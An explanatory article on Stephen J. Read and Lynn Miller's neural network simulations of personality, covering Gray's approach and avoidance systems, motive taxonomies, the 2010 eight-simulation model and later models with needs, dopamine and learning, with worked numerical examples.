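# Stephen J. Read's neural network models of motivation and personality

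## Personality traits as patterns of motives

Stephen J. Read is a social psychologist at the University of Southern California who builds computer models of human motivation and personality. Lynn C. Miller, a personality psychologist at the same university, has worked with him since the 1980s. They hold that personality traits such as shyness or helpfulness arise from motives, the things a person is disposed to seek or avoid, such as friendship or rejection. To test this idea, they simulate people, or "virtual personalities", in neural networks, which are programs made of simple linked units loosely modelled on brain cells. Read later co-wrote two papers that draw on the same view of motivation to discuss the safety of artificial general intelligence modelled on the human brain.

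Read earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 1981, according to USC Dornsife, the college where he teaches, and then spent a year at Yale with Robert Abelson. Abelson had written a book with Roger Schank on how people follow stories by working out the characters' goals and plans, and those terms recur in Read's work on traits. Lynn Carol Miller's doctorate is also from Texas, and her USC Annenberg profile lists virtual environments and intelligent agents among her research tools.

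### Stable people, changeable behaviour

Research on the structure of personality describes how people differ overall, such as how talkative someone is compared with other people. Researchers who study dynamics look for the mechanism that makes the same person talk all evening at a friend's party and say nothing in a meeting the next morning. The two traditions mostly use different theories and constructs, as Read, Droutman and Miller point out in *Virtual Personalities*, a 2017 chapter, and some psychologists see no need to join them. Read and Miller wanted one model that accounted for both structure and dynamics.

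In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that the correlation between a trait measure and actual behaviour rarely exceeded about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour, which leaves a great deal for situations to explain. He and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the pattern in how a person's behaviour varies across situations is itself stable and part of personality. William Fleeson then asked people to report their behaviour repeatedly during everyday life. As Read, Droutman and Miller summarise his results, people differed consistently in their average behaviour, but each person varied across situations at least as much as people differed from one another. A model of personality therefore needs to produce both the consistent averages and the variation across situations.

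On the structural side the best-known result is the Big Five: openness (curiosity, inventiveness), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (warmth, consideration) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). These come out of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated answers. Researchers give a large sample a questionnaire about typical behaviour, feelings and beliefs, and compute the correlation between every pair of items. The method then treats each answer as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus an error:

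$$x_i = \lambda_{i1}f_1 + \lambda_{i2}f_2 + \dots + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's answer to item $i$, each $f$ is the person's standing on one factor, and each $\lambda$ is a "loading", the weight of that factor in that item. If the factors are uncorrelated and the items and factors are in standard units, the expected correlation between two items is the sum of the products of their loadings. Two items that load 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, and zero on the others, should correlate at 0.56. A computer finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and the researcher names each factor after the items that load heavily on it. Researchers usually find five factors, though the rival HEXACO scheme adds a sixth for honesty and humility.

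*Primary Emotional Systems and Personality* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017) describes the Big Five as a taxonomy drawn from what people say about themselves and others. The procedure used to derive it doesn't rely on a theory of the mind. Factor analysis determines how many dimensions are needed to describe people's answers, but the axes can point in many directions and fit equally well. McNaughton and Corr (2014) therefore write in *Approach, avoidance, and their conflict* that it is "little more than an act of faith" to assume that the causes of personality line up with the factors. Read and Miller agree that the Big Five don't identify these causes, and they look for them in motivation.

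### Gray's two systems, and then three

They based the broad outline on the work of Jeffrey Gray, a British psychologist who traced personality differences to brain systems for reward and punishment. Gray's behavioural approach system (BAS) responds to signs of reward and produces active approach. In the original theory, a behavioural inhibition system (BIS) responded to signs of punishment and handled avoidance. People differ in how sensitive each system is, meaning how strongly the whole system responds to a given input. Personality researchers commonly match approach sensitivity to extraversion and avoidance sensitivity to neuroticism. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, a 2025 review of how those traits relate to the appraisals behind emotions, also treats the link between neuroticism and sensitivity to punishment as well established. However, the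 match depends on how researchers define the trait dimensions. Gray's own anxiety dimension, for example, combined neuroticism and introversion.

In 2000 Gray and Neil McNaughton revised the theory by assigning flight, fighting and freezing to a separate fight-flight-freeze system (FFFS), which now handles avoidance. They kept the name BIS for a system that detects conflict between goals, above all between approach and avoidance. When a hungry animal smells food beside a predator, the approach system and the FFFS are both strongly active. According to McNaughton and Corr, the two activations add together to produce arousal but subtract from each other when the animal chooses what to do, so it becomes highly aroused but neither approaches nor flees. The BIS then suppresses both responses and substitutes cautious behaviour such as risk assessment. Part of the evidence for a separate system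 comes from anti-anxiety drugs, which change behaviour under conflict but do not affect pure approach or pure avoidance.

"BIS" has a different meaning in much of the work since 2000 than in earlier work. Read's later papers therefore use the terms "approach system" and "avoidance system" instead of Gray's labels. The avoidance system does roughly what the BIS did in Gray's original theory and what the FFFS does in the revised theory.

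### Taking a trait apart

Two broad systems cannot explain why one person is helpful and another domineering, since both may respond strongly to reward. For narrower traits Read and Miller had an account of their own, which they worked out between 1987 and 1990 and from which Read, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model*, trace the later simulations. On this account a trait is a structure of goals, plans, resources and beliefs. The goals are the core of it, and people differ above all in how active each goal chronically is. (Read's papers often use "goal" and "motive" interchangeably. Strictly, crossing a room can be a goal without anyone caring about it for its own sake, whereas a motive has some force behind it, like wanting water when thirsty.)

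*The Personality-Enabled Architecture for Cognition (PAC)*, a 2008 paper by Read, Miller and colleagues on virtual characters for games and training, uses "helpful" as an example of a trait. It breaks the trait down into a motive to help others, beliefs about whether others deserve help, plans for helping, and the resources those plans need. For example, a helpful passer-by who sees a traveller stuck at the foot of a staircase with a heavy suitcase wants to help, thinks the traveller deserves it, knows to take one end and climb, and has a sound back and a minute to spare. With a bad back, the same passer-by still wants to help but walks on or fetches someone stronger. If the traveller has just sworn at a porter, the passer-by no longer thinks the traveller deserves help and probably doesn't offer it. Someone without the motive walks past even with a sound back.

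A count of helpful acts would give these people the same score. Counting acts was a serious approach at the time. In *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions*, Buss and Craik (1981) treated a disposition such as gregariousness as a category of acts, some more central than others, much as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Read and Miller proposed that an act is central to a trait when it serves the goal behind that trait.

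They tested this in 1990 with D. K. Jones, using behaviours and ratings that David Buss had supplied. Participants judged how far each behaviour achieved the goals associated with a trait. Those judgments strongly predicted how typical of the trait the behaviour seemed and how confidently people inferred the trait from it. This is good evidence about how observers organise trait words, but it doesn't show whether the motives cause the behaviour, because a person can read a motive into an act that came from habit or circumstance.

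### A list of motives

A model built from motives needs a list of them, but psychologists have never agreed on one. In the 1930s William McDougall proposed 13 instincts and Henry Murray 44 "variables of personality"; Abraham Maslow later proposed five kinds of need. In 2001 Ada Chulef, Read and David Walsh gathered 135 motives from this literature and asked people to group them by similarity of meaning. Their list contained very few things that people try to avoid, a serious limitation for a theory that is half about avoidance.

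In *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) filled the gaps and repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Some of the added motives came from an earlier study in which people read descriptions of individuals with particular traits, 43 traits in all, and listed the motives such individuals would have. The new list had 161 motives, including "a world at peace" and "to procrastinate". The researchers analysed the sortings of 489 US residents aged 18 to 70, who dragged the motives into groups on a screen, which took about 45 minutes. Rating every pair directly would have required 12,880 judgments from each person. For each pair of motives, the researchers counted how many people had put the two in the same group. A clustering program then merged the most similar motives into groups, and those groups into larger ones, forming a tree.

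The tree has three main branches. Meaning includes morality, religion and self-actualisation; communion includes social life, family and health; agency includes mastery and financial success. These divide into nine clusters and then into 44 narrow ones, such as "avoid rejections" and "leadership". Three of the authors decided by discussion where to set the cutoff for the 44 clusters.

This taxonomy gave the modellers a list of specific motives and some guidance on which belong together. Read's page on the taxonomies at USC Dornsife describes them as a way to identify the motives that matter in a given context, so that his group can measure and model them. The taxonomy does not separate approach from avoidance, so the models must take that division from another source. Most avoidance motives ended up in a single cluster under communion, but "avoiding failure" fell under agency and "avoiding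 impure acts" under religion. This need not conflict with Gray's theory, because the sorters judged what the motives mean and could not judge which brain system handles them. The list itself is also open to dispute. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, a 2021 paper, excludes pain avoidance as a mere reflex and self-actualisation as a consciously planned objective, whereas Talevich and colleagues include both avoiding physical harm and self-actualisation.

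### Neural networks and Leabra

A neural network consists of nodes and the links between them. Each node has an activation level, and each link has a weight, which is positive if the link excites the node it leads to and negative if it inhibits that node. A node multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its link and adds up the results. Suppose a "make friends" node receives an activation of 1.0 from a "people chatting" node over a link of weight 0.8, and an activation of 0.5 from an "all strangers" node over a link of weight −0.6. Its net input is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The node then usually passes this sum through an S-shaped function, which keeps its activation between 0 and 1. With the common choice $1/(1+e^{-x})$, an input of 0.5 gives an activation of about 0.62.

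Modellers arrange nodes in layers, and nodes in the same layer can compete. If "make friends" and "take charge" both become active, the stronger one can suppress the other. The modeller can also set how many nodes stay active at once. Networks often have hidden layers between the input and output layers, and the nodes in them learn to respond to combinations of features. For example, someone may welcome parties and welcome strangers but find a party full of strangers threatening, and a hidden node can learn to represent that combination.

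A network learns by changing its weights. Hebbian learning strengthens a link when the nodes at both ends are active together, so it picks up correlations. Error-correcting learning compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

Read's group builds its models in Leabra, an architecture from the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly that combines both kinds of learning in one rule. Leabra includes competition within layers. It also calculates excitation and inhibition separately for each node, as if they were currents through different channels in a nerve cell, and assumes that connections between brain areas generally run in both directions. A modeller can therefore turn a psychological idea such as "more sensitive to reward" into a particular setting. Read and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using Leabra does not entitle them to make claims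 about the detailed neural organisation of the systems they model, and that their work concentrates on what those systems do.

### The first virtual personalities

*The Conceptual Nervous System and Personality* had already used neural networks to explore Gray's 1970 theory. In *Virtual Personalities*, Read and Miller (2002) put specific motives inside the broad systems. Their network has an approach system and an avoidance system, still called BAS and BIS. Each contains agentic goals, which concern individual achievement, and communal goals, which concern relations with other people. For example, being in charge would be an agentic goal of the approach system, and escaping rejection would be a communal goal of the avoidance system.

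A further system sets the level of disinhibition or constraint, both in the two goal systems and in the part of the network that produces behaviour. According to the 2008 paper on virtual characters, inhibition widens the gap between strongly and weakly active motives, so a highly constrained character keeps to its strongest motive while a disinhibited one reacts to whatever it encounters. Read, Droutman and Miller think this system "probably" corresponds to conscientiousness. Unlike Gray and McNaughton's revised BIS, it operates whether or not any motives are in conflict.

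Read and Miller made individuals by changing the settings. One is the sensitivity of a whole system. Another is the baseline activation of a single motive, meaning how active it is before the situation adds anything. The virtual characters of 2008 show how a baseline can work over time. When an event has no bearing on a motive, its activation drifts back towards the baseline $S$ by a fixed fraction $k$ of the remaining distance:

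$$R_n = R_{n-1} + k(S - R_{n-1})$$

If the baseline is 0.2 and $k$ is 0.5, a motive that an insult has raised to 0.8 falls to 0.5 and then to 0.35. A character with a higher baseline settles at a higher level and needs less provocation next time.

In the 2002 simulations, Read and Miller ran virtual personalities through sets of situations, which they varied either randomly or systematically. Different personality settings produced distinct patterns of behaviour that fitted classic distinctions, including the Big Five and the temperaments. High sensitivity in the avoidance system should make an individual react to all kinds of faint threats, which looks like neuroticism, whereas a high baseline for avoiding rejection alone should produce something narrower, closer to shyness. Because situations also affect the motives, the same individual can be bold in one place and timid in another with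 the same settings.

These mechanisms are therefore sufficient to produce recognisable personality types. The result is weaker evidence that people work the same way, because Read and Miller already had the classic distinctions in mind when they chose the motives and settings. Read's group ran a more demanding test with later versions of the model. They factor-analysed the behaviour of a large number of virtual personalities, as researchers do with questionnaire answers, to see whether factors resembling the Big Five would emerge.

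## The 2010 model and its eight simulations

Read, Monroe, Brownstein, Yang, Chopra and Miller published a fuller version of the network in *Psychological Review* in 2010 as *A Neural Network Model of the Structure and Dynamics of Human Personality*. As in the 2002 model, agentic and communal motives sit inside an approach system and an avoidance system, and a general level of inhibition acts on both. The researchers ran eight simulations, each meant to reproduce something psychologists already knew about people. Ashley Brown's 2017 doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *The Dynamics of Affect*, describes all eight as background for a different model of Gray's theory.

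### From the situation to an action

The network starts from a description of a situation, which covers where the simulated person is, who else is there and what the person is doing. It also takes in the person's resources, such as money, time and useful personal qualities. Read's group counted these as part of the person, but counted physical resources such as alcohol as part of the situation.

The situation features connect to the motives through a hidden layer, so the network can treat a drink with the boss as a distinct situation and not just as "boss" plus "bar".

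The motives come next, and include finding a mate, keeping good relations with friends and with people of higher or lower rank, and avoiding physical harm. According to Brown, how active a motive becomes depends on the situation, the link weights learned in training, the motive's baseline activation, the sensitivity of the system it belongs to, and the strength of inhibition.

A second hidden layer receives the situation, the resources and the motives, and connects them to 43 behaviours, including drinking alcohol, working extra hard and telling jokes. A strong motive alone therefore doesn't determine what the person does. For example, someone who badly wants company may buy a round of drinks in a bar, but not without money, and not in a library. Resources play the same role in Read and Miller's older account of traits.

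The behaviours then compete, and the virtual personality performs the winning one. Read and colleagues later explained that motives compete only with other motives in the same system. A wish for friends can suppress a wish for status, but it doesn't directly weaken a fear of rejection. The wish for friends and the fear of rejection can both be strong at once, and the conflict between them takes place among the behaviours they support. Because the model is probabilistic, the researchers had to look at how often a virtual personality did something rather than rely on a single run.

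In the 2010 network, a sociable pattern of behaviour has to come out of motives, resources and system settings, because no node stands for extraversion or any other broad trait. By contrast, a 2005 model by Poznanski and Thagard for video game characters, which Brown also reviews, has seven personality nodes, including "Extraversion" and "Disagreeableness". The modeller makes a character extraverted by turning up the extraversion node. Such a model can show what extraverts do, but it can't explain what extraversion consists of.

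### Training

Before training, the network had no useful links between parties and friendship, or between deadlines and work. The researchers trained it on pairs that matched a situation with either the motives it could satisfy or suitable behaviours. They used feedback to adjust the weights until the network had learned which situations offer a chance to pursue which motives (their affordances) and which behaviours serve those motives.

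They then confirmed that the network produced the right behaviours for the situations it was trained on, and that small changes to those situations did not make its behaviour vary wildly. The second check matters because a network can memorise its examples and then respond erratically to anything slightly unfamiliar, whereas most people at a party carry on roughly as before if one guest leaves.

Evidence for the researchers' theory of personality has to come from what happens when they change the model's settings. Sensible behaviour at a party is no evidence for the theory, because the researchers supplied the pairs.

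### Two guests at one party

Three kinds of setting distinguish one virtual personality from another: the sensitivity of each system, the baseline activation of each motive, and the strength of inhibition. A simplified formula shows how they differ. (Leabra's own calculation has more terms, and the numbers below are invented for illustration.) Let a motive's activation be

$$m = b + s\,x - g$$

where $b$ is the baseline of that motive, $s$ is the sensitivity of its system, $x$ is the input from the situation and $g$ is inhibition. A result below zero counts as zero.

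Ana and Ben go to a work party where they know almost nobody. The party offers both of them the same chance of making friends and the same risk of rejection.

| Motive | Baseline | Sensitivity | Input | Inhibition | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: make friends | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ana: avoid rejection | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ben: make friends | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
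| Ben: avoid rejection | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If each motive supports its own behaviours equally well, Ana starts talking to strangers and Ben stands near the door. Ben's motive to make friends is exactly as strong as Ana's, though an observer might conclude that he doesn't care for company. When an old friend of his arrives, the input for rejection drops from 0.5 to 0.2. His motive to avoid rejection falls to 0.54, below his motive to make friends, and he joins the conversation even though none of his settings has changed.

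Inhibition works differently because it lowers every motive. If Ana's inhibition rises to 0.4, her motive to make friends drops to 0.5 and her motive to avoid rejection drops to zero. She still talks to people, but with less enthusiasm and without worrying about rejection.

### Reward, threat and control of behaviour

The researchers first found that raising or lowering a whole system's sensitivity strongly affected how active that system became and how often it produced behaviour. This is the least surprising of the eight results, since sensitivity is defined as the strength of the system's response. But it shows that a difference in one broad setting still affects behaviour after passing through two hidden layers and a competition among 43 behaviours, as the usual match between approach sensitivity and extraversion requires.

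The next simulation concerned distance from a goal. People often agree to give a speech months ahead and want to cancel the night before. Read's group built two asymmetries into the network to capture this. With a positivity offset, the approach system is the more active of the two when there is little input. With a negativity bias, the avoidance system responds more steeply as input grows. As an illustration, let $p$ run from 0 (far away) to 1 (immediate), and let

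$$\text{approach} = 0.3 + 0.4p, \qquad \text{avoidance} = 0.1 + 0.9p$$

Approach is stronger at a distance, the two are equal at $p = 0.4$, and avoidance is stronger beyond that point. The network likewise produced more approach than avoidance when goals were far off, and more avoidance as they drew nearer. This result agrees with the experimental psychologist Neal Miller's classic account of approach-avoidance conflict, though the two asymmetries make it almost inevitable. Brown took only the positivity offset from this network, because its other details seemed less likely to make an important difference to a simulation's output.

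A third simulation introduced individual differences during training. A network trained with avoidance motives more active than approach motives later produced more avoidance in the same situations. Hebbian learning may explain this, because if a motive is twice as active, each event strengthens the links to it about twice as much. Two people could then have the same mixture of kind and unkind encounters, and the more threat-sensitive one would form stronger links between other people and danger. Brown compares this with Zinbarg and Mohlman's 1998 finding that people high in avoidance motivation learn cues for punishment more quickly. The comparison is a little loose, because the amount of avoidance after training only indirectly measures how fast the network learned.

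The simulation of competition between the approach and avoidance systems has larger consequences for research on real people. Because the two systems competed for control of behaviour, behaviour did not rise in a straight line with a system's activation. Lowering Ben's motive to avoid rejection from 0.9 to 0.85 would not change his behaviour, but lowering it from 0.82 to 0.77 would move him to the middle of the room.

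Alan Pickering, a former student of Gray's, had shown in 1997 how badly such curves can mislead researchers. Brown recounts that Pickering gave simulated people reward and punishment sensitivities drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. In one condition the cues for reward and punishment were equally strong; in the other the reward cue was twice as strong. The stronger cue had its greatest effect on people with medium reward sensitivity. Because the rise and fall cancelled out, reward sensitivity had no significant linear correlation with response to reward, even though it helped produce that response. When Pickering doubled the strength of all the cues, the correlation became negative.

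A questionnaire study that finds no link between reward sensitivity and behaviour may therefore be consistent with Gray's theory. But if positive, null and negative correlations can all be consistent with the theory, a study can test it only when researchers specify the strength of the cues and the shape of the curve in advance.

Competition between systems can also make their outputs correlate when their sensitivities do not. In a later model by Smillie, Pickering and Jackson, which Brown also describes, simulated people with randomly drawn sensitivities each went through 200 events. The outputs of their reward and punishment systems correlated at −0.53. Researchers who saw only the outputs might think that sensitivity to reward and sensitivity to punishment were opposite ends of one trait.

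In the simulation of inhibition, higher inhibition lowered activation in both the approach and avoidance systems and made virtual personalities switch behaviours less often. The lower activation can explain the less frequent switching. If a person is writing a report and inhibition keeps the motives to chat or eat too weak to take over, the person keeps writing. This looks like the self-discipline in conscientiousness rather than timidity, because inhibition also weakens fear-driven behaviour.

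### Narrow traits from single motives

The remaining simulations dealt with traits narrower than the Big Five. In one, the researchers changed only the settings of particular motives and resources, leaving approach, avoidance and inhibition as they were. This was enough to simulate sociability (part of extraversion), industriousness (part of conscientiousness) and confidence (part of low neuroticism).

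The previous simulation suggested that conscientious behaviour comes from strong inhibition, but this one produced some of that behaviour, industriousness, without changing inhibition. One person may work hard because they are good at ignoring distractions, and another because they care more about the work. Counting their hours at the desk wouldn't show which explanation applies. Pickering reached a related position about Gray's theory. By 2008 he no longer treated a system's sensitivity as equivalent to a person's questionnaire answers, since those answers depend on several systems acting together.

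Another simulation combined motive and resource settings with system settings to create the communal side of extraversion, the warm, friendly part of the trait. Brown likens it to what Colin DeYoung calls enthusiasm, as opposed to assertiveness. The virtual personality's sociability varied with the situation, much as Fleeson found when he followed people through everyday life. This is a better test of the theory than the simulation of sensitivity, because one mechanism has to produce both a sociable tendency and departures from it.

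The match is still only qualitative. Brown wrote in 2017 that no earlier simulation of Gray's theory or related theories had modelled real data in any detail. Brown's own model simulated three published studies, with a median correlation of 0.73 between the real and simulated effect sizes.

The last and narrowest simulation modeled rejection sensitivity. *Neural Dynamics of Rejection Sensitivity* (Kross, Egner and colleagues, 2007) defines this trait as a tendency to "anxiously expect, readily perceive, and intensely react to rejection". Read's group changed the strengths of only two avoidance motives and made the avoidance system slightly more sensitive than the approach system. The virtual personality became more socially withdrawn.

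These settings match parts of the definition fairly well. An avoidance motive that is already active needs little provocation, which resembles readily perceiving rejection, and a sensitive avoidance system reacts intensely. Anxious expectation is harder to find in the settings because it is a belief about what other people will do, and this model could represent such a belief only in the learned links between situations and motives. Withdrawal can also have different causes, since a weak motive to make friends could keep someone at home just as well as a strong motive to avoid rejection.

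USC Dornsife's *Neural Network Models* (2023), a page about Read's laboratory, describes running a model as a "plausibility test/existence proof" for the theory behind it. The eight simulations fit this description. They show that a single network with motives organised in this way can produce broad traits, narrow traits and variation across situations, but they do not rule out other arrangements that would produce the same behaviour.

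### Which of Gray's systems is the avoidance system?

Brown finds that the 2010 network closely resembles Gray and McNaughton's revised theory, which also has three parts. Brown places the model nearer to Gray's original theory on one point, because Read's group likened their avoidance system to the BIS. Under the revised theory, the avoidance system would seem to correspond to the FFFS, the approach system to the BAS, and general inhibition to the revised BIS.

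The labels came from the group's earlier work. The 2002 paper *Virtual Personalities* already called the avoidance system "BIS", two years after Gray and McNaughton's 2000 book had reassigned avoidance to the FFFS. Fifteen years later, the chapter *Virtual Personalities* still referred to an "Avoidance or Behavioral Inhibition System" and cited that book in support.

One could treat this as a matter of names and simply relabel the avoidance system "FFFS". The network would then have no BIS, however, because its general inhibition does a different job. The equation for the BIS in Pickering's model of the revised theory, which Brown reproduces, makes the difference plain. With simpler symbols, the change in BIS activation $B$ at each step is

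$$\Delta B = k_1\,w\,A\,F\,(M - B) - k_3 B$$

Here $A$ is the output of the approach system, $F$ is the output of the FFFS, $w$ is the person's BIS sensitivity, $M$ is the maximum activation, and $k_1$ and $k_3$ are constants. The product $AF$ drives the BIS. If approach is at 0.8 and fear at 0.1, the product is 0.08, and the BIS barely responds. If both are at 0.6, the product is 0.36. If either is zero, the BIS's activation decays. When active, the BIS suppresses approach and strengthens the FFFS, which makes the person more cautious.

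General inhibition in Read's network does not depend on conflict, so a virtual personality with conflicting hunger and fear is no more inhibited than one with nothing to fear.

This affects what the models predict. When Corr and McNaughton removed the BIS from their own simulation of the revised theory, they found more reward-seeking at intermediate and high levels of punishment. In Pickering's simulations, adding a BIS made the approach system less likely to gain control, most of all in people of moderate reward sensitivity. In a model by Fua, Revelle and Ortony, published in the same year as Read's, conflict also triggers a tendency to gather information, so a simulated creature faced with food and danger investigates. Read's network might learn something similar, since its second hidden layer can respond to a combination of active motives. But the researchers would have to train it to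 do so, whereas the revised theory attributes the response to conflict to a dedicated brain system.

In 2018 Read and colleagues, now including Brown, dropped the BAS and BIS labels "to avoid confusion". The new names fit what the two systems do in the network and no longer suggest that it contains a BIS in either sense. Their 2018 outline of the network includes an executive system that can strengthen a motive the person is keeping in mind, but still no system that becomes active because two motives conflict.

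## Bodily needs, learning and brain mechanisms in the later models

The 2010 network responds to a situation and to a person's resources, but not to how long ago the person last ate, slept or saw a friend. The 2017 and 2018 models include an interoceptive state, a record of current needs such as hunger, fatigue and loneliness. Read's group also described how each act changes the needs and the situation that led to it, so that what a virtual personality does at one moment affects what it does next.

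### From need to act and back

For each motive, the network combines the strength of the relevant cue in the situation with the strength of the matching need. The result is wanting, the current strength of desire for a reward. Read and colleagues took this rule from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who argues that wanting is the product of cue strength and need strength.

Suppose a cake on the table is a cue of strength 0.9. If a person's hunger is 0.8 before lunch and 0.1 after, the product of cue and hunger falls from 0.72 to 0.09. Adding them would give 1.7 and 1.0, so the person would still want the cake more than half as much after lunch as before. Multiplication acts as a gate because neither input has much effect when the other is close to zero.

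The gate's product is zero when no food is in sight, so a hungry person in an empty room would not go and look for any. The researchers therefore added a direct link from needs to seeking behaviours, which makes a very hungry or lonely person look for a place that offers food or company.

A node in a neural network adds up its inputs, so the network has to learn to multiply. In his notes to *Personality/Motivational Dynamics in the Everyday Life of a College Student*, an undated version of the program, Read describes using training examples to teach the network a "roughly multiplicative" relationship between cue, need and motive. The network has seven situation features (such as a friend, a library or a bed) and seven needs. Five approach motives cover company, achievement, food, sex and sleep, and two avoidance motives cover social rejection and physical harm. Five of the network's 12 behaviours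 are seeking behaviours.

The model then adds the motive's baseline activation to the result, so a student with a high baseline for company wants some company even when the need for it is zero.

From here, motives and then behaviours compete as in the 2010 model, but the winning behaviour now changes the inputs for the next step. Eating reduces hunger, which the researchers call satiation, and leaves less food on the table, which they call consummation. Other inputs change without the person acting, as when hunger grows with time or a friend walks in. Read also planned to include delays, since a meal takes a while to reduce hunger. In that version of the student program, he had worked out the time steps but not yet implemented them.

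An illustration with invented numbers shows why a sociable person eventually leaves a party. Let wanting be

$$W = b + s\,c\,n$$

where $b$ and $s$ are again the baseline and the sensitivity, $c$ is the cue and $n$ is the need. Ana has a baseline of 0.2 for company and a sensitivity of 1.0. There is no bed at the party, so her tiredness acts through the direct link to seeking behaviour, with a weight of 0.9.

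| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Cue for company | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Need for company | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wanting company | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Tiredness | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Urge to go home to bed | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| What Ana does | Talks to friends | Goes home |

By the second step Ana has talked for hours, so she needs company less, and there are few people left she hasn't spoken to. She is also more tired. If her tiredness had stayed at 0.4, her urge to go home would still be 0.36, just below her wish for company, and she would stay a little longer. A guest with the same needs but a baseline of 0.5 would want company at 0.68 and would also stay. Ana's personality settings are the same at both steps, but someone who saw her only at the second might take her for an introvert.

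### Executive control and dopamine

The 2018 model includes an executive system that maintains a goal and sends extra activation to the matching motive. Without this system, the strongest desire of the moment always wins. If a student wants company at a strength of 0.7 and achievement at 0.5, an extra 0.3 raises achievement to 0.8, so the student keeps working on an essay even while friends are laughing next door.

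People can differ in how well they hold a goal in mind against competition and in how strongly that goal affects their motives. Read and colleagues connect both differences with the more deliberate side of conscientiousness. They attribute the automatic side to general inhibition, which made virtual personalities switch behaviours less often in the 2010 model. Some kinds of impulsivity would then require both a strong approach system and weak executive control.

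Another setting represents dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the 2018 account, a higher tonic (steady background) level of dopamine makes the approach system more sensitive to cues and needs, and the avoidance system less sensitive to threats. The two effects depend on different receptors, D1 and D2. Read and colleagues cite considerable evidence that tonic dopamine is a major factor in extraversion and openness. They are more tentative about serotonin, which may strengthen avoidance and so contribute to neuroticism.

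In the student program, dopamine instead raises the baseline activation of approach motives and lowers that of avoidance motives. In terms of the formula above, dopamine changes $s$ in the 2018 description and $b$ in the student program. Suppose cue times need is 0.5. Raising sensitivity from 1.0 to 1.4 adds 0.2 to wanting, and so does raising the baseline by 0.2. When cue times need is zero, the higher sensitivity adds nothing, but the higher baseline still adds 0.2. An extravert with higher sensitivity would therefore be keener only when something attractive turned up, while one with a higher baseline would be keener all the time. Measuring people in dull situations could help to distinguish these two possibilities.

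### How the network learns, and where in the brain

The student program learns in two stages, which correspond to Pavlovian and instrumental learning. In Pavlovian learning, an animal or person learns that a cue predicts a reward or punishment, and the network learns links from situations and needs to motives. In instrumental learning, an animal or person learns which act obtains a reward or avoids a punishment, and the network learns links between motives and behaviours. The researchers can run the stages in either order.

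When the trained halves of the model run together, a cue can prompt a behaviour that was never paired with it in training. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. For example, a rat learns that a tone predicts food and, separately, that pressing a lever produces food. If it later hears the tone when the lever is available, it presses harder. Read and colleagues propose that this process underlies "a tremendous amount of human behavior". At a dance party, cues for friendship and romance activate motives, which then activate the behaviours the person has learned for satisfying them.

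Learning also lets the model produce differences between people who start out alike. Someone rejected both at home and at school may come to associate being around people with rejection, and become anxious in those places in particular. Learning can also widen small initial differences. For example, extraverts may spend more time with other people and so have more chances to learn which situations are rewarding.

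The 2018 model lacks a broader form of transfer, in which a cue for one reward strengthens the pursuit of others. Read and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had learned to press a button for popcorn. A cue for popcorn made them press more, and so did a cue for cashew nuts. Similarly, a cue for good company might increase interest in new experiences, which could help explain why extraversion and openness are correlated. The group was still developing a version of the model that includes this transfer.

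After enough practice, a cue can trigger an act directly, without a motive. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times, for example, may keep pressing when it is full. The network represents such habits with a link from the situation to behaviour that bypasses the motives. This matters for the theory of traits because someone who goes out every Friday from habit may look sociable without currently wanting company.

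Read and colleagues assign each process to a part of the brain:

| Process in the model | Proposed brain region |
|---|---|
| Registering cues | Sensory and other cortical areas |
| Recording needs | Posterior insula |
| Learning which cues predict rewards | Amygdala |
| Wanting | Amygdala and nucleus accumbens |
| Supplying dopamine | Ventral tegmental area and substantia nigra |
| Keeping a goal in mind | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
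| Linking acts to outcomes | Caudate |
| Habit | Putamen |

Fairly direct evidence supports the separation of habit from motivated action. Damage to the caudate makes behaviour insensitive to how much the animal currently wants the reward, while damage to the putamen removes habitual responding and restores behaviour that depends on the goal. The simulations add no evidence about location in the brain, because the network would behave the same way if the labels in the right-hand column were different. The mapping also simplifies what some regions do. For instance, other parts of the insula contribute to attention, action control and error detection.

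The 2018 model leaves out liking, the pleasure of getting a reward. Berridge distinguishes it from wanting and links it to the brain's opioids, whereas wanting depends strongly on dopamine. The model can therefore represent how much a person wants a cigarette, but not whether they enjoy it. It also leaves out phasic dopamine, the brief changes in dopamine that typically occur when a reward is better or worse than expected. These changes are important for learning, so the network's training is at best a partial account of how people acquire their motives.

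### Recovering the Big Five

In the 2017 chapter *Virtual Personalities*, Read, Droutman and Miller asked whether separate motives could give rise to the Big Five. They built a network with motives organised into approach and avoidance systems and trained it to associate different clusters of behaviour with different motives. They then simulated many individuals with different chronic motivations in a variety of situations and factor-analysed their behaviour.

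The resulting factors corresponded to the motive structures in the network, and the researchers recovered the Big Five from them. As in the 2010 model, no node represents a broad trait, so the traits appear only when someone compares the behaviour of many simulated people.

However, the researchers built much of this result into the simulation by deciding which behaviours belonged with which motives and making the motives vary from person to person. Suppose training links both "tells jokes" and "starts conversations" to a motive for company. Simulated people with a stronger motive for company will then tend to do both more often, so the two behaviours correlate and factor analysis groups them together. If the researchers had built in seven well-separated groups of motives, seven factors might well have emerged. The simulation therefore cannot explain why questionnaires usually produce five.

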